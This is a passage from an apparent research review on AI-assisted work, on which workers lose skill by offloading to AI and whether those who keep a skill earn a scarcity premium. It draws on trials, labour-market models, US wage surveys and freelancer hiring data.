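Autor explains the result by arguing that only lawyers with "foundational mental models" could improve their underlying skill. A senior lawyer already understands how a claim can fail, so when the AI suggests a wording she would not have chosen, she can compare it with her own and perhaps learn something. A junior lawyer may notice only that the wording sounds plausible.

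*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a small study of 20 professionals, fits this account. It found that experts more often split a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often handed over the task, pasted in the result and checked only its surface. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished, so a junior may look slow to her employer when she is learning the most.

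However, experience has not always protected people. The Polish doctors were experienced, and so were some of the programmers who learned less about Trio when they used AI. The students Schwarcz described on the American Arbitration Association podcast were still in law school, but AI helped them.

One possible explanation is that people keep a skill if they go on using it, whatever their seniority. If senior patent lawyers normally review drafts without AI, they probably kept practising the skill that researchers later tested. The Polish doctors, by contrast, had AI help with detecting growths, the skill that researchers measured. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, senior lawyers who start handing their reviews to AI might lose the advantage they now seem to have.

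### Schooling and earlier attainment

Formal education may also affect which workers lose skill. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course, while the better educated group had completed more than half of one. Each person received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop. They had to find the cause in a short report and reply with a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

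Without the AI assistant, better educated people scored 0.548 SD higher than less educated people, but only 0.139 SD higher when both groups had it, so the assistant closed three quarters of the gap. Less educated people with the assistant also scored far higher than better educated people without it.

Those who had used the assistant then lost access to it. The boss, who had not yet read the reply, asked what had caused the problem, and everyone had to explain it alone and answer two multiple-choice questions. The better educated led by 0.300 SD among people who had worked without AI and by 0.200 SD among those who had used it. The difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance.

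Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than similar people who had worked without it, while better educated people showed no clear change. This counts against the idea that people with less schooling are bound to lose out.

But the follow-up questions came only minutes later and concerned the same cafeteria or shop, so someone who had read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it. The improvement came entirely from the question that asked for the diagnosis, and scores on the multiple-choice questions did not change. Testing whether people had become better at solving business problems would have required giving them a new one.

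The two groups used the assistant about equally often, sending almost three messages each on average. The better educated gave it more specific instructions and were more likely to mix its text with their own. The less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in its whole answer, though most users overall did this. If people worked this way for years, the better educated might get more practice from the same tool, but the experiment took 21 minutes and cannot show whether they would.

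Among schoolchildren, earlier attainment may matter in a similar way. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD, and that stronger students gained most. An AI tutor can therefore raise a class's average score while widening the gap between its students. In the Argentine trial, less educated people gained most from AI, but their gains were in work they did with its help. The two trials also differ in almost every other respect, so their results don't contradict each other.

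### Equal output, unequal skill

Much research seems to show that AI helps weaker workers catch up, and Cruces and colleagues review a good deal of it. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, AI raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 30% or more, while the most experienced agents hardly improved. Among 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, the half who started out weaker improved by about 43% and the stronger half by 17%. These figures measure what people produced while they had the AI.

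Suppose a manager marks two workers' reports out of 100. Working alone, one worker would score 40 and the other 70. An AI can write a report that scores 65, and each worker submits the better of their own report and the AI's. The scores are now 65 and 70, so the gap has fallen from 30 points to 5, although neither worker has learned or forgotten anything.

If the weaker worker stops practising, the value of her own reports might fall to 30. She would still submit the AI's reports, which are worth 65, so the manager wouldn't notice the decline until the AI was unavailable. If a newer AI writes reports worth 80, both workers will submit those, and the manager will no longer see any difference between the workers.

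Real workers edit the AI's output, so the arithmetic is never this simple. The data science trial by Wiles and colleagues comes fairly close, though, since ChatGPT helped consultants perform closer to the level of expert data scientists without measurably adding to their knowledge. Some workers seem aware of the problem. Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026) reports on a study of such workers, but their impressions can't replace a test of their skills.

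Equal output doesn't prove that the weaker worker has failed to learn. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) mentions a field study suggesting that inexperienced employees retained what they had learned with AI.

The same caution applies when AI widens the gap in output. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the experienced ones gained most, and a trial in Kenya in which AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and harmed those who were doing badly. The stronger entrepreneurs may just have been better at telling good advice from bad, so their higher profits don't show that they learned anything from the advice.

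### Freelancers, income, age, sex and country

None of the trials above compared freelancers with employees, so they don't show which group loses more skill. Employees often receive training along with an AI tool. The patent lawyers, for instance, had optional lessons and a library of ready-made prompts. Freelancers usually have to arrange these for themselves and have no senior colleague to correct their work, so they might lose more skill. But a freelancer who can't answer a client's question may lose the client, which is a strong reason to stay in practice. Freelancers' pay doesn't show whether they have lost skill, because it depends on demand as well as ability.

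The available figures on income mostly concern exposure to AI. *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* (Monroe, 2025) finds that better-paid workers are more exposed, though this depends on how people use the AI. These workers may have more opportunities to offload work, but many are presumably also experienced, like the lawyers who gained. Exposure alone can't show which effect is larger.

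Age is easy to confuse with experience, but someone who had just become a lawyer at 45 would have counted as a junior in the patent trial. The best-known figures on age are about jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found a 16% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Young people without jobs cannot learn at work, and those with jobs may learn less, since Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) reports that AI is removing some of the tasks that train junior lawyers. Neither source measures what young people can do unaided.

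The Argentine trial included similar numbers of men and women but mainly compared education groups. A difference between the sexes could arise only because men and women tend to hold different jobs, so a useful study would have to compare men and women who do the same work.

The opportunity to offload work varies widely between countries. HavenlonLabs (2026), in *AI时代，效率正在消灭学徒期*, cites an International Labour Organization estimate that 34% of workers in high-income countries are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. Skill loss may therefore affect a larger share of workers in rich countries, but it could be worse for an affected worker in a poor country, where trainees may have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

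## When scarcity raises the pay of those who keep a skill

Offloading work to AI may leave fewer patent lawyers who can draft without it. Those who keep the skill can charge more for it only if clients still want it and have no easy substitute.

### A formula for the premium

The elasticity of demand, written e below, describes how readily buyers cut back when a price rises. If e is 2, a 1% rise in the pay for a skill leads employers to hire about 2% less of it. If e is the same at every wage, pay changes as follows:

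new wage ÷ old wage = (demand ratio ÷ supply ratio)^(1/e)

The supply ratio is the number of people who have the skill now, divided by the number who had it before. The demand ratio is the number of people employers would now hire at the old wage, divided by the number they would have hired at that wage before.

If 40 of the 100 specialists in a field lose the skill and demand holds, employers still want 100 at the old wage but can find only 60. They bid up the wage until they want only 60. With an elasticity of demand of 2, the number they want is inversely proportional to the square of the wage, so pay rises by a factor of the square root of 100/60, or about 29%.

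Now suppose that AI also halves demand, so that employers want only 50 specialists at the old wage while 60 are looking for work. Pay falls by about 9%, even though the skill has become much rarer. A 40% fall in demand, equal to the fall in supply, is enough to eliminate the premium.

The table shows how pay would change after 40% of specialists lost the skill. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the formula.

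| Demand at the old wage | e = 1.4 | e = 2 | e = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | +44% | +29% | +14% |
| Down 20% | +23% | +15% | +7% |
| Down 50% | −12% | −9% | −4% |

The right elasticity for a single skill is hard to know. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, apply an equation of the same form to whole occupations and note that estimates for skilled and unskilled labour typically lie between 1.4 and 2. Autor and Thompson use 4 to illustrate their own model numerically. Employers can probably replace one narrow skill more easily than skilled labour in general, which would make the premium smaller.

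Even when demand holds, the field's total income can fall. If the number of specialists drops from 100 to 60 and those who remain each earn 29% more, the field as a whole earns about 23% less.

The formula also assumes the loss of skill is permanent. In practice, higher pay gives people a reason to start practising again and students a reason to enter the field. If half of those who had lost the skill regained it, the 29% premium would shrink to 12%. A skill that takes fifteen years to build protects its owner from this competition for much longer than one people can recover in a few weeks.

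### The cost of an AI as a ceiling

Nobody will keep paying more for a skill than it costs to have an AI do the job equally well. Suppose a specialist charges $100 an hour and scarcity would raise that to $129. If an AI can do the same hour's work for $110, the rate will rise only to about $110. If the AI can do it for $5, hardly anyone will be able to live off that work, however few specialists are left.

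The "equally well" condition is hard to meet. The AI may cost far more than its subscription price, because its mistakes and the time spent checking its work also cost money. Some clients also want a person who can explain the result and take responsibility for it.

A law that requires a licensed professional can keep pay above the ceiling, but professionals then earn the extra money because of their licence, so a lawyer who had forgotten how to draft would benefit as much as one who remembered.

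### Unaided skill as insurance

A simple calculation shows how much an employer might pay for someone who catches the AI's failures.

Suppose a firm uses AI in 1,000 cases a year and the AI fails in 2% of them, or 20. Each failure that nobody catches costs the firm $50,000. An expert catches 80% of the failures and misses 4, whereas a deskilled checker, who could not do the work without AI, catches 40% and misses 12. Hiring the expert instead of the deskilled checker prevents eight losses a year, worth $400,000 in total.

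If a better AI fails in only 0.2% of cases, there will be two failures a year, and the expert's advantage will be worth just $40,000, even though she is as skilled as before. If she costs $100,000 a year more than the deskilled checker, the firm breaks even at a failure rate of 0.5%, and below that it saves money by letting her go. These numbers are also illustrative.

Firms may respond to better AI by using it for work where failures cost more. If each missed failure cost $500,000 instead of $50,000, the expert would be worth $400,000 again, even at the lower failure rate. A cautious firm might also pay more than the average loss used in this calculation. People buy fire insurance for more than their expected loss because a fire could ruin them, and a hospital might keep an expert for the same reason.

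Other changes would make her less valuable. She may get worse at catching failures if she rarely sees one. If her catch rate fell from 80% to 60%, her advantage over the deskilled checker would halve. The firm might also have a second AI check the first. If the second AI caught 75% of the failures, her advantage over it would be worth only $100,000 at the original failure rate. She would be worth more if she caught failures that the second AI tended to miss, and the firm might then want both.

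The $400,000 is the most the firm would pay for her advantage, and she may get much less. If dozens of equally good experts apply for the job, competition will keep her pay close to what they could earn elsewhere. To earn much more than that, she needs to have few rivals and the failures she prevents need to cost the firm a lot. Even then, she has to bargain with the firm over the gain.

### Which tasks the machine takes over

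A worker's pay also depends on which of her tasks AI takes over, as it did with earlier automation.

Autor and Thompson compare two groups of American clerks who both lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and still handled the problems that required training. Stock and inventory clerks lost some of their more demanding tasks, such as flagging items that had fallen below a government support price, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing.

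Between 1980 and 2018, typical hourly pay for accounting clerks rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. In Autor and Thompson's explanation, removing the simple tasks leaves a job that fewer people can do, whereas removing the difficult ones opens the job to more people, who then compete for it.

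They tested this on 303 occupations by comparing official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words were, on the theory that descriptions of expert work need terms such as "conduit". Proofreaders, for example, no longer place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board. This was one of their simplest tasks, so the average expertise of their remaining tasks rose. Dispatchers no longer reroute telegraph and submarine cable circuits, which took more expertise than their other tasks did on average, so their average fell.

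When the expertise required for an occupation's tasks rose by one standard deviation, the occupation's pay rose by about 18% relative to other occupations. But a rise of only 0.1 standard deviations was associated with about 5% fewer workers.

Occupations can change for many reasons, so Autor and Thompson also tried to isolate the effect of automation. Using only the 1977 descriptions, they calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks. Relative pay later rose in the occupations predicted to gain expertise and fell in those predicted to lose it.

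This is good evidence that the kind of task matters, but it doesn't show that experts who stayed in their jobs got a rise, because average pay also goes up when the least skilled workers leave. Autor and Thompson found signs of both effects, but their data were not precise enough to show how much each contributed. Changes in expertise also accounted for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that their other factors left unexplained.

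Telephone operators and the operators of lathes, textile machines and office machines fit the theory badly. Employment in all four occupations collapsed. In the test based on routine tasks, the expected link between expertise and employment appears only when Autor and Thompson leave these four out. They note that their model assumes every job includes some simple tasks that machines cannot do. This was a reasonable simplification for the computers of 1980 to 2018, but it is much less safe for AI. A telephone operator who could still work a switchboard perfectly in 2018 had a very rare skill, but almost no employer needed it.

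The model also implies that an expert can't take several years of rising pay as assurance that her skill is safe. As machines take over harder tasks, they first do more of her supporting work, which makes her more productive and raises her pay. Her pay keeps rising until machines can do the hardest task in her occupation. Then anyone can enter it, and pay drops at once to the level of unskilled work, though real employers would take longer to adjust.

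### Rivals who depend on AI

The formula at the start of this section counts people who have the skill. But if a client only wants a good draft, anyone who can produce one with AI is a competitor. Suppose 40% of patent lawyers can no longer draft unaided but still write good drafts with AI. The supply of drafts hasn't fallen. Scarcity can raise pay only for work that these lawyers cannot do even with AI.

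AI may also let people who never had the skill do the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger give the examples of nurse practitioners who carry out parts of a diagnosis and paralegals who prepare documents that used to require a lawyer. They describe a race between productivity and scarcity, in which AI can raise pay by making each worker more productive but also reduces it by lowering the barrier to entry.

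With an elasticity of 2, their approximation for small changes implies that pay rises if productivity grows by a larger percentage than newcomers would add to the workforce at current wages. If AI makes patent lawyers 20% more productive but would attract newcomers equal to 30% of the profession, their pay falls.

Even the benefit of higher productivity depends on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper. If the elasticity of demand is above 1, they buy enough to raise demand for the people who do the work. If it is below 1, the extra business doesn't make up for the faster work, and the result is fewer jobs or lower pay. Hosseini and Lichtinger assume that it is above 1, as do Autor and Thompson. But Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks in their study may have fallen because customers needed only so much accounting.

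To estimate who would gain, Hosseini and Lichtinger had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations. They also used AI ratings to judge which tasks AI could take over and how much easier it would make the rest, then put the results into a model of the labour market.

In the simulation, workers in the upper middle of the pay range become more productive but lose much of their protection from competition. Those at the very top do best, because even though AI lowers the barrier to their occupations, so few people are close to qualified that hardly anyone new gets in. Low-paid workers also gain a little, because some of their colleagues move up to better jobs, which leaves less competition. Overall, pay becomes more unequal between occupations.

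A second version of the model accounts for the time people need to retrain. In this version, easier entry alone reduces pay inequality between occupations by about 9% in the long run, and roughly 80% of that reduction happens within nine years. An expert might therefore have several years of high pay before new competitors finish retraining.

All of these results are simulated, and Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that the AI ratings are difficult to validate. They do cite a study of real job advertisements by Klein Teeselink and Carey, which covered 39 countries after the release of ChatGPT. It found that automation raised advertised wages when it increased the expertise an occupation required, but not when it reduced that expertise.

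The main simulation also leaves out the possibility that firms replace workers with AI. When Hosseini and Lichtinger add it, inequality may rise sharply or even fall, depending on assumptions they say are hard to determine. This omission is serious because an expert's pay depends heavily on whether AI can replace her.

### How much skill is enough

Someone can keep part of a skill and earn nothing extra for it. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, examines a case with three levels of skill, using coding as an example. Basic knowledge remains useful for giving AI instructions and spotting obvious problems. Advanced expertise, such as the ability to design complex systems, pays much better. People between these levels are in an "AI-substitution trap", where they can do roughly what AI can do and earn no more than those who know only the basics.

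This gives schools a reason to teach students either just the basics or enough to reach the advanced level. Students who stop in between have spent time they could have used to learn another skill. Even the advanced level is worthwhile only if it pays more than the student could have earned by spending those years on something else.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the three levels of pay, which Peterson assumes rather than derives. The model also leaves open whether AI will raise or lower experts' pay, so it cannot show that they will earn a growing premium. It is more useful as a warning to people who keep up a moderate level of skill to protect themselves, since they might practice a lot for no financial reward. This is also a practical problem for anyone who wants to become an expert, because they must first spend time at that moderate level.

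Peterson's broader worry is that schools will steer students towards skills that AI is about to make less valuable. AI can also make those skills easier to teach, and a school that looks only at test results will then teach more of them. In a pilot survey, 20 educators tended to expect AI to help most with teaching the skills that an AI-generated index ranked as easiest to replace. The sample was tiny, and the index reflects expectations about the future, so the survey only makes the worry plausible.

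*The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (Hidalgo-Pérez, 2026) also has a threshold, but it comes from the effort of supervising AI. A worker who knows too little spends more time looking for the AI's mistakes than she saves by using it. A worker above the threshold finds them quickly and gets more done. Staying above it requires regular learning, because expertise loses about 6% of its value each year, partly through forgetting and partly because AI changes which knowledge is useful.

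Learning takes time, and people differ in how much they can spare. Hidalgo-Pérez calls the time, savings and job security that let someone study "positional capital". In the main simulation, one worker can spend half her working time on learning and another only 8%. Both start above the threshold. Over ten years, the first keeps her expertise and her pay rises by 13.5%. The second falls below the threshold after about two and a half years, her employer stops building AI into her work, and her pay ends up 28.7% lower. The first worker's pay goes from 1.33 times the second's to 2.12 times.

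The model has no scarcity premium, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "positional scarcity". Each worker's pay depends only on her own output, so one worker's loss of skill doesn't raise another's pay. A worker who learns to direct AI earns more, but she would earn just as much if everyone else had learned it too.

The size of the pay gap also depends heavily on the assumed difference in study time. In another set of simulations, where the second worker starts out less skilled, the first worker earns 2.7 times as much as the second after ten years even without any supervision cost, compared with 3.1 times in the full model. This casts doubt on Hidalgo-Pérez's claim that without that cost, AI would help every worker and the polarization would disappear. Few workers can spend half of every week learning, so the 13.5% rise is probably out of reach for many experts as well.

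Even so, under the model, the people who keep a skill may be those who could afford to practise it, which the simple formula doesn't account for. Any premium would then go mainly to workers who were already better off.

### What a lasting premium would require

None of these four models fully covers the case of a worker who keeps a skill while others lose it. In the models of Autor and Thompson and of Hosseini and Lichtinger, pay responds to scarcity, but no one loses skills. In Hidalgo-Pérez's model, workers lose expertise, but this doesn't affect what others can charge. Peterson takes the pay for each level of skill as given. The idea that skilled people will profit from other people's offloading therefore rests mainly on basic supply-and-demand reasoning.

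A senior patent lawyer who can draft without AI will see her pay rise and stay high only if the number of people with that skill falls more than demand for it does. This also requires that AI cannot do the work equally well for less money, that lawyers who depend on AI cannot use it to replace her, and that potential rivals need years to learn or regain the skill.

Employers must also be able to recognize the skill before they will pay more for it. A firm that sees only AI-assisted drafts will probably pay all its lawyers about the same, including those who kept up the skill. Testing lawyers without AI would help, but someone has to think of doing it before the skill is needed.

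Programming is a hard test of these conditions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimization tasks. The cost of AI now limits pay for such work. A programmer who can still do it by hand is unlikely to earn a lasting premium, even if most of her colleagues have forgotten how.

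A programmer also has to decide what the software should do and deal with the consequences if it goes wrong. Autor and Thompson's results suggest that experts can do well when machines take over the simpler part of their work. But METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so they may soon be able to do the rest of the job too.

Even a model that outperforms skilled programmers on average could occasionally make an expensive mistake that one of them would have caught. An expert's value as insurance depends on such mistakes. As models improve, however, they are likely to make fewer of them and to get better at checking one another's work. Both changes reduce what an employer would pay a human checker, unless the stakes rise just as quickly.

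A pay premium seems most likely to last where a person must take over at once and no other AI is available, because the price of AI then doesn't limit what the skill is worth. Even then, the premium depends on how many such people employers need. An airline wants a capable pilot on every flight, but a law firm may need only one lawyer who can draft while the AI assistant is down.

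## What pay and hiring data show so far

The large surveys that economists use to study wages record people's jobs, hours and education, but don't test what anyone can do without AI. An airline can use a simulator to test how well a pilot flies by hand, but nobody runs tests like this on a whole workforce. Researchers have to rely on stand-ins for skill, usually years of schooling, years of experience or, for freelancers, reputation with past clients.

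Two patent lawyers who took the same degree and qualified in the same year look identical in a survey that measures skill by education and experience, even if only one can still draft a claim alone. Experience is an especially rough measure because economists often estimate it as age minus years of schooling minus six, which also counts years out of work.

Even with an accurate measure of experience, wage data could mislead. Suppose a year of practice used to give a worker four units of skill, each raising her pay by 1%. If she now offloads much of her work to AI, she may learn only three units a year. But if the price of skill has risen so that each unit adds 1.5%, a year of experience will raise her pay by 4.5% instead of 4%. Someone who saw only the wages couldn't tell that she was learning less.

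### Schooling and experience after ChatGPT

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) examines how pay for schooling and experience changed in the United States. It uses about 656,000 earnings records from January 2018 to June 2026 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. The paper ranks occupations by an index of AI exposure that other researchers built before ChatGPT. It then compares the most exposed quarter, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers, construction labourers and waiters.

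For each group, the researchers estimated how much more people earned than others in the same occupation for an extra year of schooling or experience. They then subtracted the other group's change after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from the exposed group's change. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in the value of education.

The results are in log points, each equal to roughly 1% of pay. Before ChatGPT, a year of schooling added about 7.5 log points to pay in the exposed occupations and 1.7 in the others. Afterwards, the gain in the exposed occupations fell by 0.55 log points relative to the change in the others. For two people in the same exposed occupation with a four-year difference in schooling, the pay gap would have shrunk from about 35% to 32%.

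The return to one more year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people three years into their careers, showed no clear change at fifteen years, and fell by 0.12 log points at twenty-five.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Schools mostly teach codified knowledge, which people can write down. Practice teaches judgment that is hard to put into words, such as a caseworker's sense of which clients need closer attention. AI supplies codified knowledge cheaply, so a worker gets less of an advantage from having it herself. If one worker has 10 units and another has 12, the second has 20% more. If AI adds 20 units to each, they have 30 and 32, and the second worker's lead falls to under 7%.

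Judgment becomes more valuable if people need it to make good use of the knowledge that AI makes easy to get. Workers acquire judgment fastest at the start of their careers, so the early years of experience gain the most value. But some of what veterans know is routines from the old way of working, which AI makes less useful. Late in a career, this loss can outweigh the higher value of judgment.

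The explanation is plausible and accounts for all three changes. But Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that judgment and codified knowledge are complements, and they add the loss of old routines to their model because judgment alone could not explain a late-career decline. The wage data cannot show how much each mechanism contributed.

### Why a flatter slope is not a pay cut

The fall of 0.12 log points is in the value of one more year of experience for people who already have twenty-five years, not in their pay. To see how a veteran's pay changed compared with a newcomer's, one has to add up the changes for every year of experience between them.

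The table does this for exposed occupations. The last column compares the pay of people with sixteen years of schooling, roughly a bachelor's degree, with what they would have earned if pay in exposed occupations had followed pay in the other group. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report the figure for fifteen years' experience, and the other figures are approximations based on their estimates.

| Years of experience | Change relative to a newcomer (log points) | Change in a graduate's pay (log points) |
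|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.9 |
| 5 | +1.3 | −4.6 |
| 15 | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| 18 | +2.8 | −3.1 |
| 25 | +2.4 | −3.5 |
| 35 | +0.3 | −5.6 |

A graduate with twenty-five years' experience therefore has a larger pay lead over newcomers than before, even though another year of experience now adds less to pay. The lead grew only because her pay fell less than theirs, relative to what each would otherwise have earned.

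The relative gain in pay is largest in mid-career and almost gone after thirty-five years, and graduates do worse than expected at every level of experience. This does not fit a simple account in which veterans gain as others lose their skills. If people who learned their trade before AI had become scarce, pay should have risen most for those with the longest careers. A small scarcity premium could still be hidden in these averages, since many veterans may have stopped practising their skills too.

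The study also assumes that everyone's skills are fixed and only their price changes. This is reasonable for workers with twenty-five years' experience, who did most of their learning before ChatGPT. But workers with three years' experience in June 2026 had had ChatGPT available for their entire careers. The return to experience therefore rose most where the assumption is weakest. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also acknowledge that the young people who still found jobs in exposed occupations may have been unusually able. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

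### How far to trust the wage estimates

The fall in the return to schooling passes several checks. The gap in returns between the two groups was stable before ChatGPT, and no similar break appears if the release is instead dated to January 2020. Technology firms were laying off many people when ChatGPT was actually released, but excluding computer and mathematical occupations only reduces the estimated fall from 0.55 to 0.49 log points.

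High earners' pay is a bigger problem because the survey hides the exact pay of the best-paid workers to protect their privacy. These workers make up 11.5% of the exposed group and less than 1% of the other. The Census Bureau changed how it hides their pay in April 2023, months after ChatGPT's release. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat these workers' pay as an unknown amount above a threshold. When they instead use the averages that the bureau now substitutes, the fall in the return to schooling shrinks to 0.09.

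They distrust that version with good reason, because it gives every top earner in a given month the same wage, which erases any pay difference between the more and less educated among them. When they apply a single cap to all years, the fall is 0.53. That result still depends on assumptions about pay that the data don't show, and a 2026 working paper by Absawy, which uses the same survey, reports that the premium for education has risen.

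The timing is also a little odd. The return to schooling fell by 0.91 log points in the first year after ChatGPT's release, more than the average fall over the whole period. If AI were the cause, one would expect the fall to get larger as more people used AI at work.

The experience results are less certain. The early-career rise is much weaker with a different index of AI exposure. The late-career fall still appears with that index, but the return to experience at twenty-five years may already have been changing gradually before ChatGPT.

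*The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), which uses the same survey, also finds that education pays less than it did. It puts the premium for a college education at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026 on a logarithmic scale, which means college-educated workers' lead in pay shrank from about 87% to 78%. The paper links roughly 28% of the fall to AI exposure, so other causes probably account for most of it. Because both studies rely on the same survey, they could share its errors.

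### Occupations that reward experience

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas compares 205 occupations by their experience premium, defined as the percentage by which experienced workers' pay exceeds entry-level pay. The median premium is 40%. The premium is less than 10% for fast-food cooks and more than 100% for lawyers and insurance underwriters.

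Overall, wages since late 2022 had grown about as fast in occupations exposed to AI as in others. The pattern changed once Davis accounted for the experience premium. In occupations with no premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI exposure was associated with 0.28 percentage points lower wage growth. At the median premium, exposure made almost no difference. In occupations with premiums near the top of the range, the same increase was associated with about 0.2 points higher wage growth.

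Davis concludes that returns to experience are increasing in exposed occupations. This goes beyond the evidence, because the analysis gives each occupation a single experience premium and doesn't track whether that premium grew. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. If an occupation has ten juniors who earn $50,000 and ten seniors who earn $100,000, the average is $75,000. If five juniors leave and employers don't replace them, the average rises by 11% to about $83,000. Davis notes that job losses in exposed sectors have fallen disproportionately on the young, so some of the extra wage growth could have come from a smaller share of junior workers.

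Still, the finding agrees with Autor and Thompson's results on earlier automation. Textbook knowledge may be the most expert thing a new graduate can offer, but it is the easy part of an experienced colleague's job.

### Freelancers on Upwork

Freelance websites record whom clients hired and much of what those clients could see beforehand, so they come closer than wage surveys to showing how employers choose between candidates. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest of these sites, through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

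Siddiq and Zhang sorted the information in each freelancer's profile into four groups: self-description, education and work history, record on the site (including clients' ratings), and hourly rate. For each quarter, they used these groups to predict how many contracts each person would win, and calculated how far each group moved the prediction up or down. They then compared the changes after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed kinds of work. Translation was the most exposed, and audio production was among the least.

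Contracts in the most exposed work fell by about 7% relative to unexposed work. Self-descriptions, education and reputation together contributed 7.8% less to predicted hiring, while price contributed 1.1% more. In the last year of the data, the drop was 10.1% and the increase was 1.8%. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients in exposed fields now give less weight to signs of skill and more to price.

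The 7.8% is easy to misread. The four contributions have to add up to the predicted number of contracts, so when contracts fall by 7%, the total must fall by about as much. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge this and stress that price moved in the opposite direction. The figure is also hard to interpret because a profile reveals someone's occupation as well as their ability. If clients simply need fewer translators, the prediction for anyone whose profile mentions translation will fall. This will show up as a smaller contribution from the profile, even if clients still prefer good translators to bad ones as strongly as ever.

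Two other comparisons in the paper handle this problem better. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with stronger profiles won more contracts. After its release, their lead narrowed by about 6% more in the most exposed work than in unexposed work, and by about 10% more in the final year. Work also moved from expensive freelancers to cheaper ones. That shift was too small to distinguish from chance over the whole period but reached about 8% in the final year. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, work should have moved towards the expensive freelancers.

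These results count against a scarcity premium, at least for short jobs with a clear end product. A client who expects AI to make almost anyone's translation good enough has little reason to pay for a better translator. But the study measures hiring, so it doesn't show whether strong freelancers earned more or less on the contracts they still won. Siddiq and Zhang also had to use profiles and hourly rates from March 2026, which leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by then. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, a summary of the study, adds that clients may have begun posting different kinds of jobs, which the study cannot fully separate from a change in how they judge freelancers.

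### When clients can't see who is skilled

Clients might also value skill as much as before but find it harder to recognize. On Freelancer.com, a site similar to Upwork, people apply for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before AI writing tools became common, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job raised the chance of being hired about as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250.

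Employers were right to value tailored proposals. These took time to write, and people who took that time were more likely to complete the job successfully. Capable programmers also found them easier to write, so a tailored proposal was some evidence of their ability, even if the employer didn't care about prose.

Proposals written with the website's own AI tool tended to be better tailored when the freelancer had put in less effort. Once freelancers could use AI, a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted that the freelancer would finish the job, and employers became much less willing to pay extra for one.

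To estimate the consequences, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before AI, then removed the written proposals. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Freelancers' skills stayed the same in the model, but the best freelancers lost work because employers could no longer identify them. Their ratings didn't help much, since the characteristics employers could still see explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

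Employers in the simulation hired weaker people but ended up slightly better off because they also paid less. The simulation doesn't include new ways of proving ability, which skilled freelancers would have a strong reason to look for. But if employers really aren't losing out, they have little reason to pay for a better test themselves.

When clients can't test for a skill, people who keep it can earn less as it becomes rarer, the reverse of the usual effect of scarcity. Suppose a lawyer who can draft unaided is worth $1,000 more to a client than one who can't, but the client can't tell them apart. If half of all lawyers have the skill, she should be willing to pay up to $500 extra for a lawyer chosen at random. If only a tenth have it, she should pay at most $100 extra.

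Suppose a reliable test costs $50 per person. If one in ten lawyers would pass, the client has to test ten on average to find one, which costs $500 and is worth it. If only one in twenty-five would pass, the search costs $1,250 on average, and the client is better off not starting. A lawyer who is sure of her skill could instead pay for the test herself and show clients the result, as long as they trust whoever ran it.

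### Tests that AI cannot take for someone

The most direct solution is to test applicants without AI. An employer could have them correct a faulty draft, as the patent-lawyer trial did, but would need to supervise them and pay an expert to mark the answers. None of the wage studies above recorded whether workers had passed such a test, so they can't show whether people who pass earn more.

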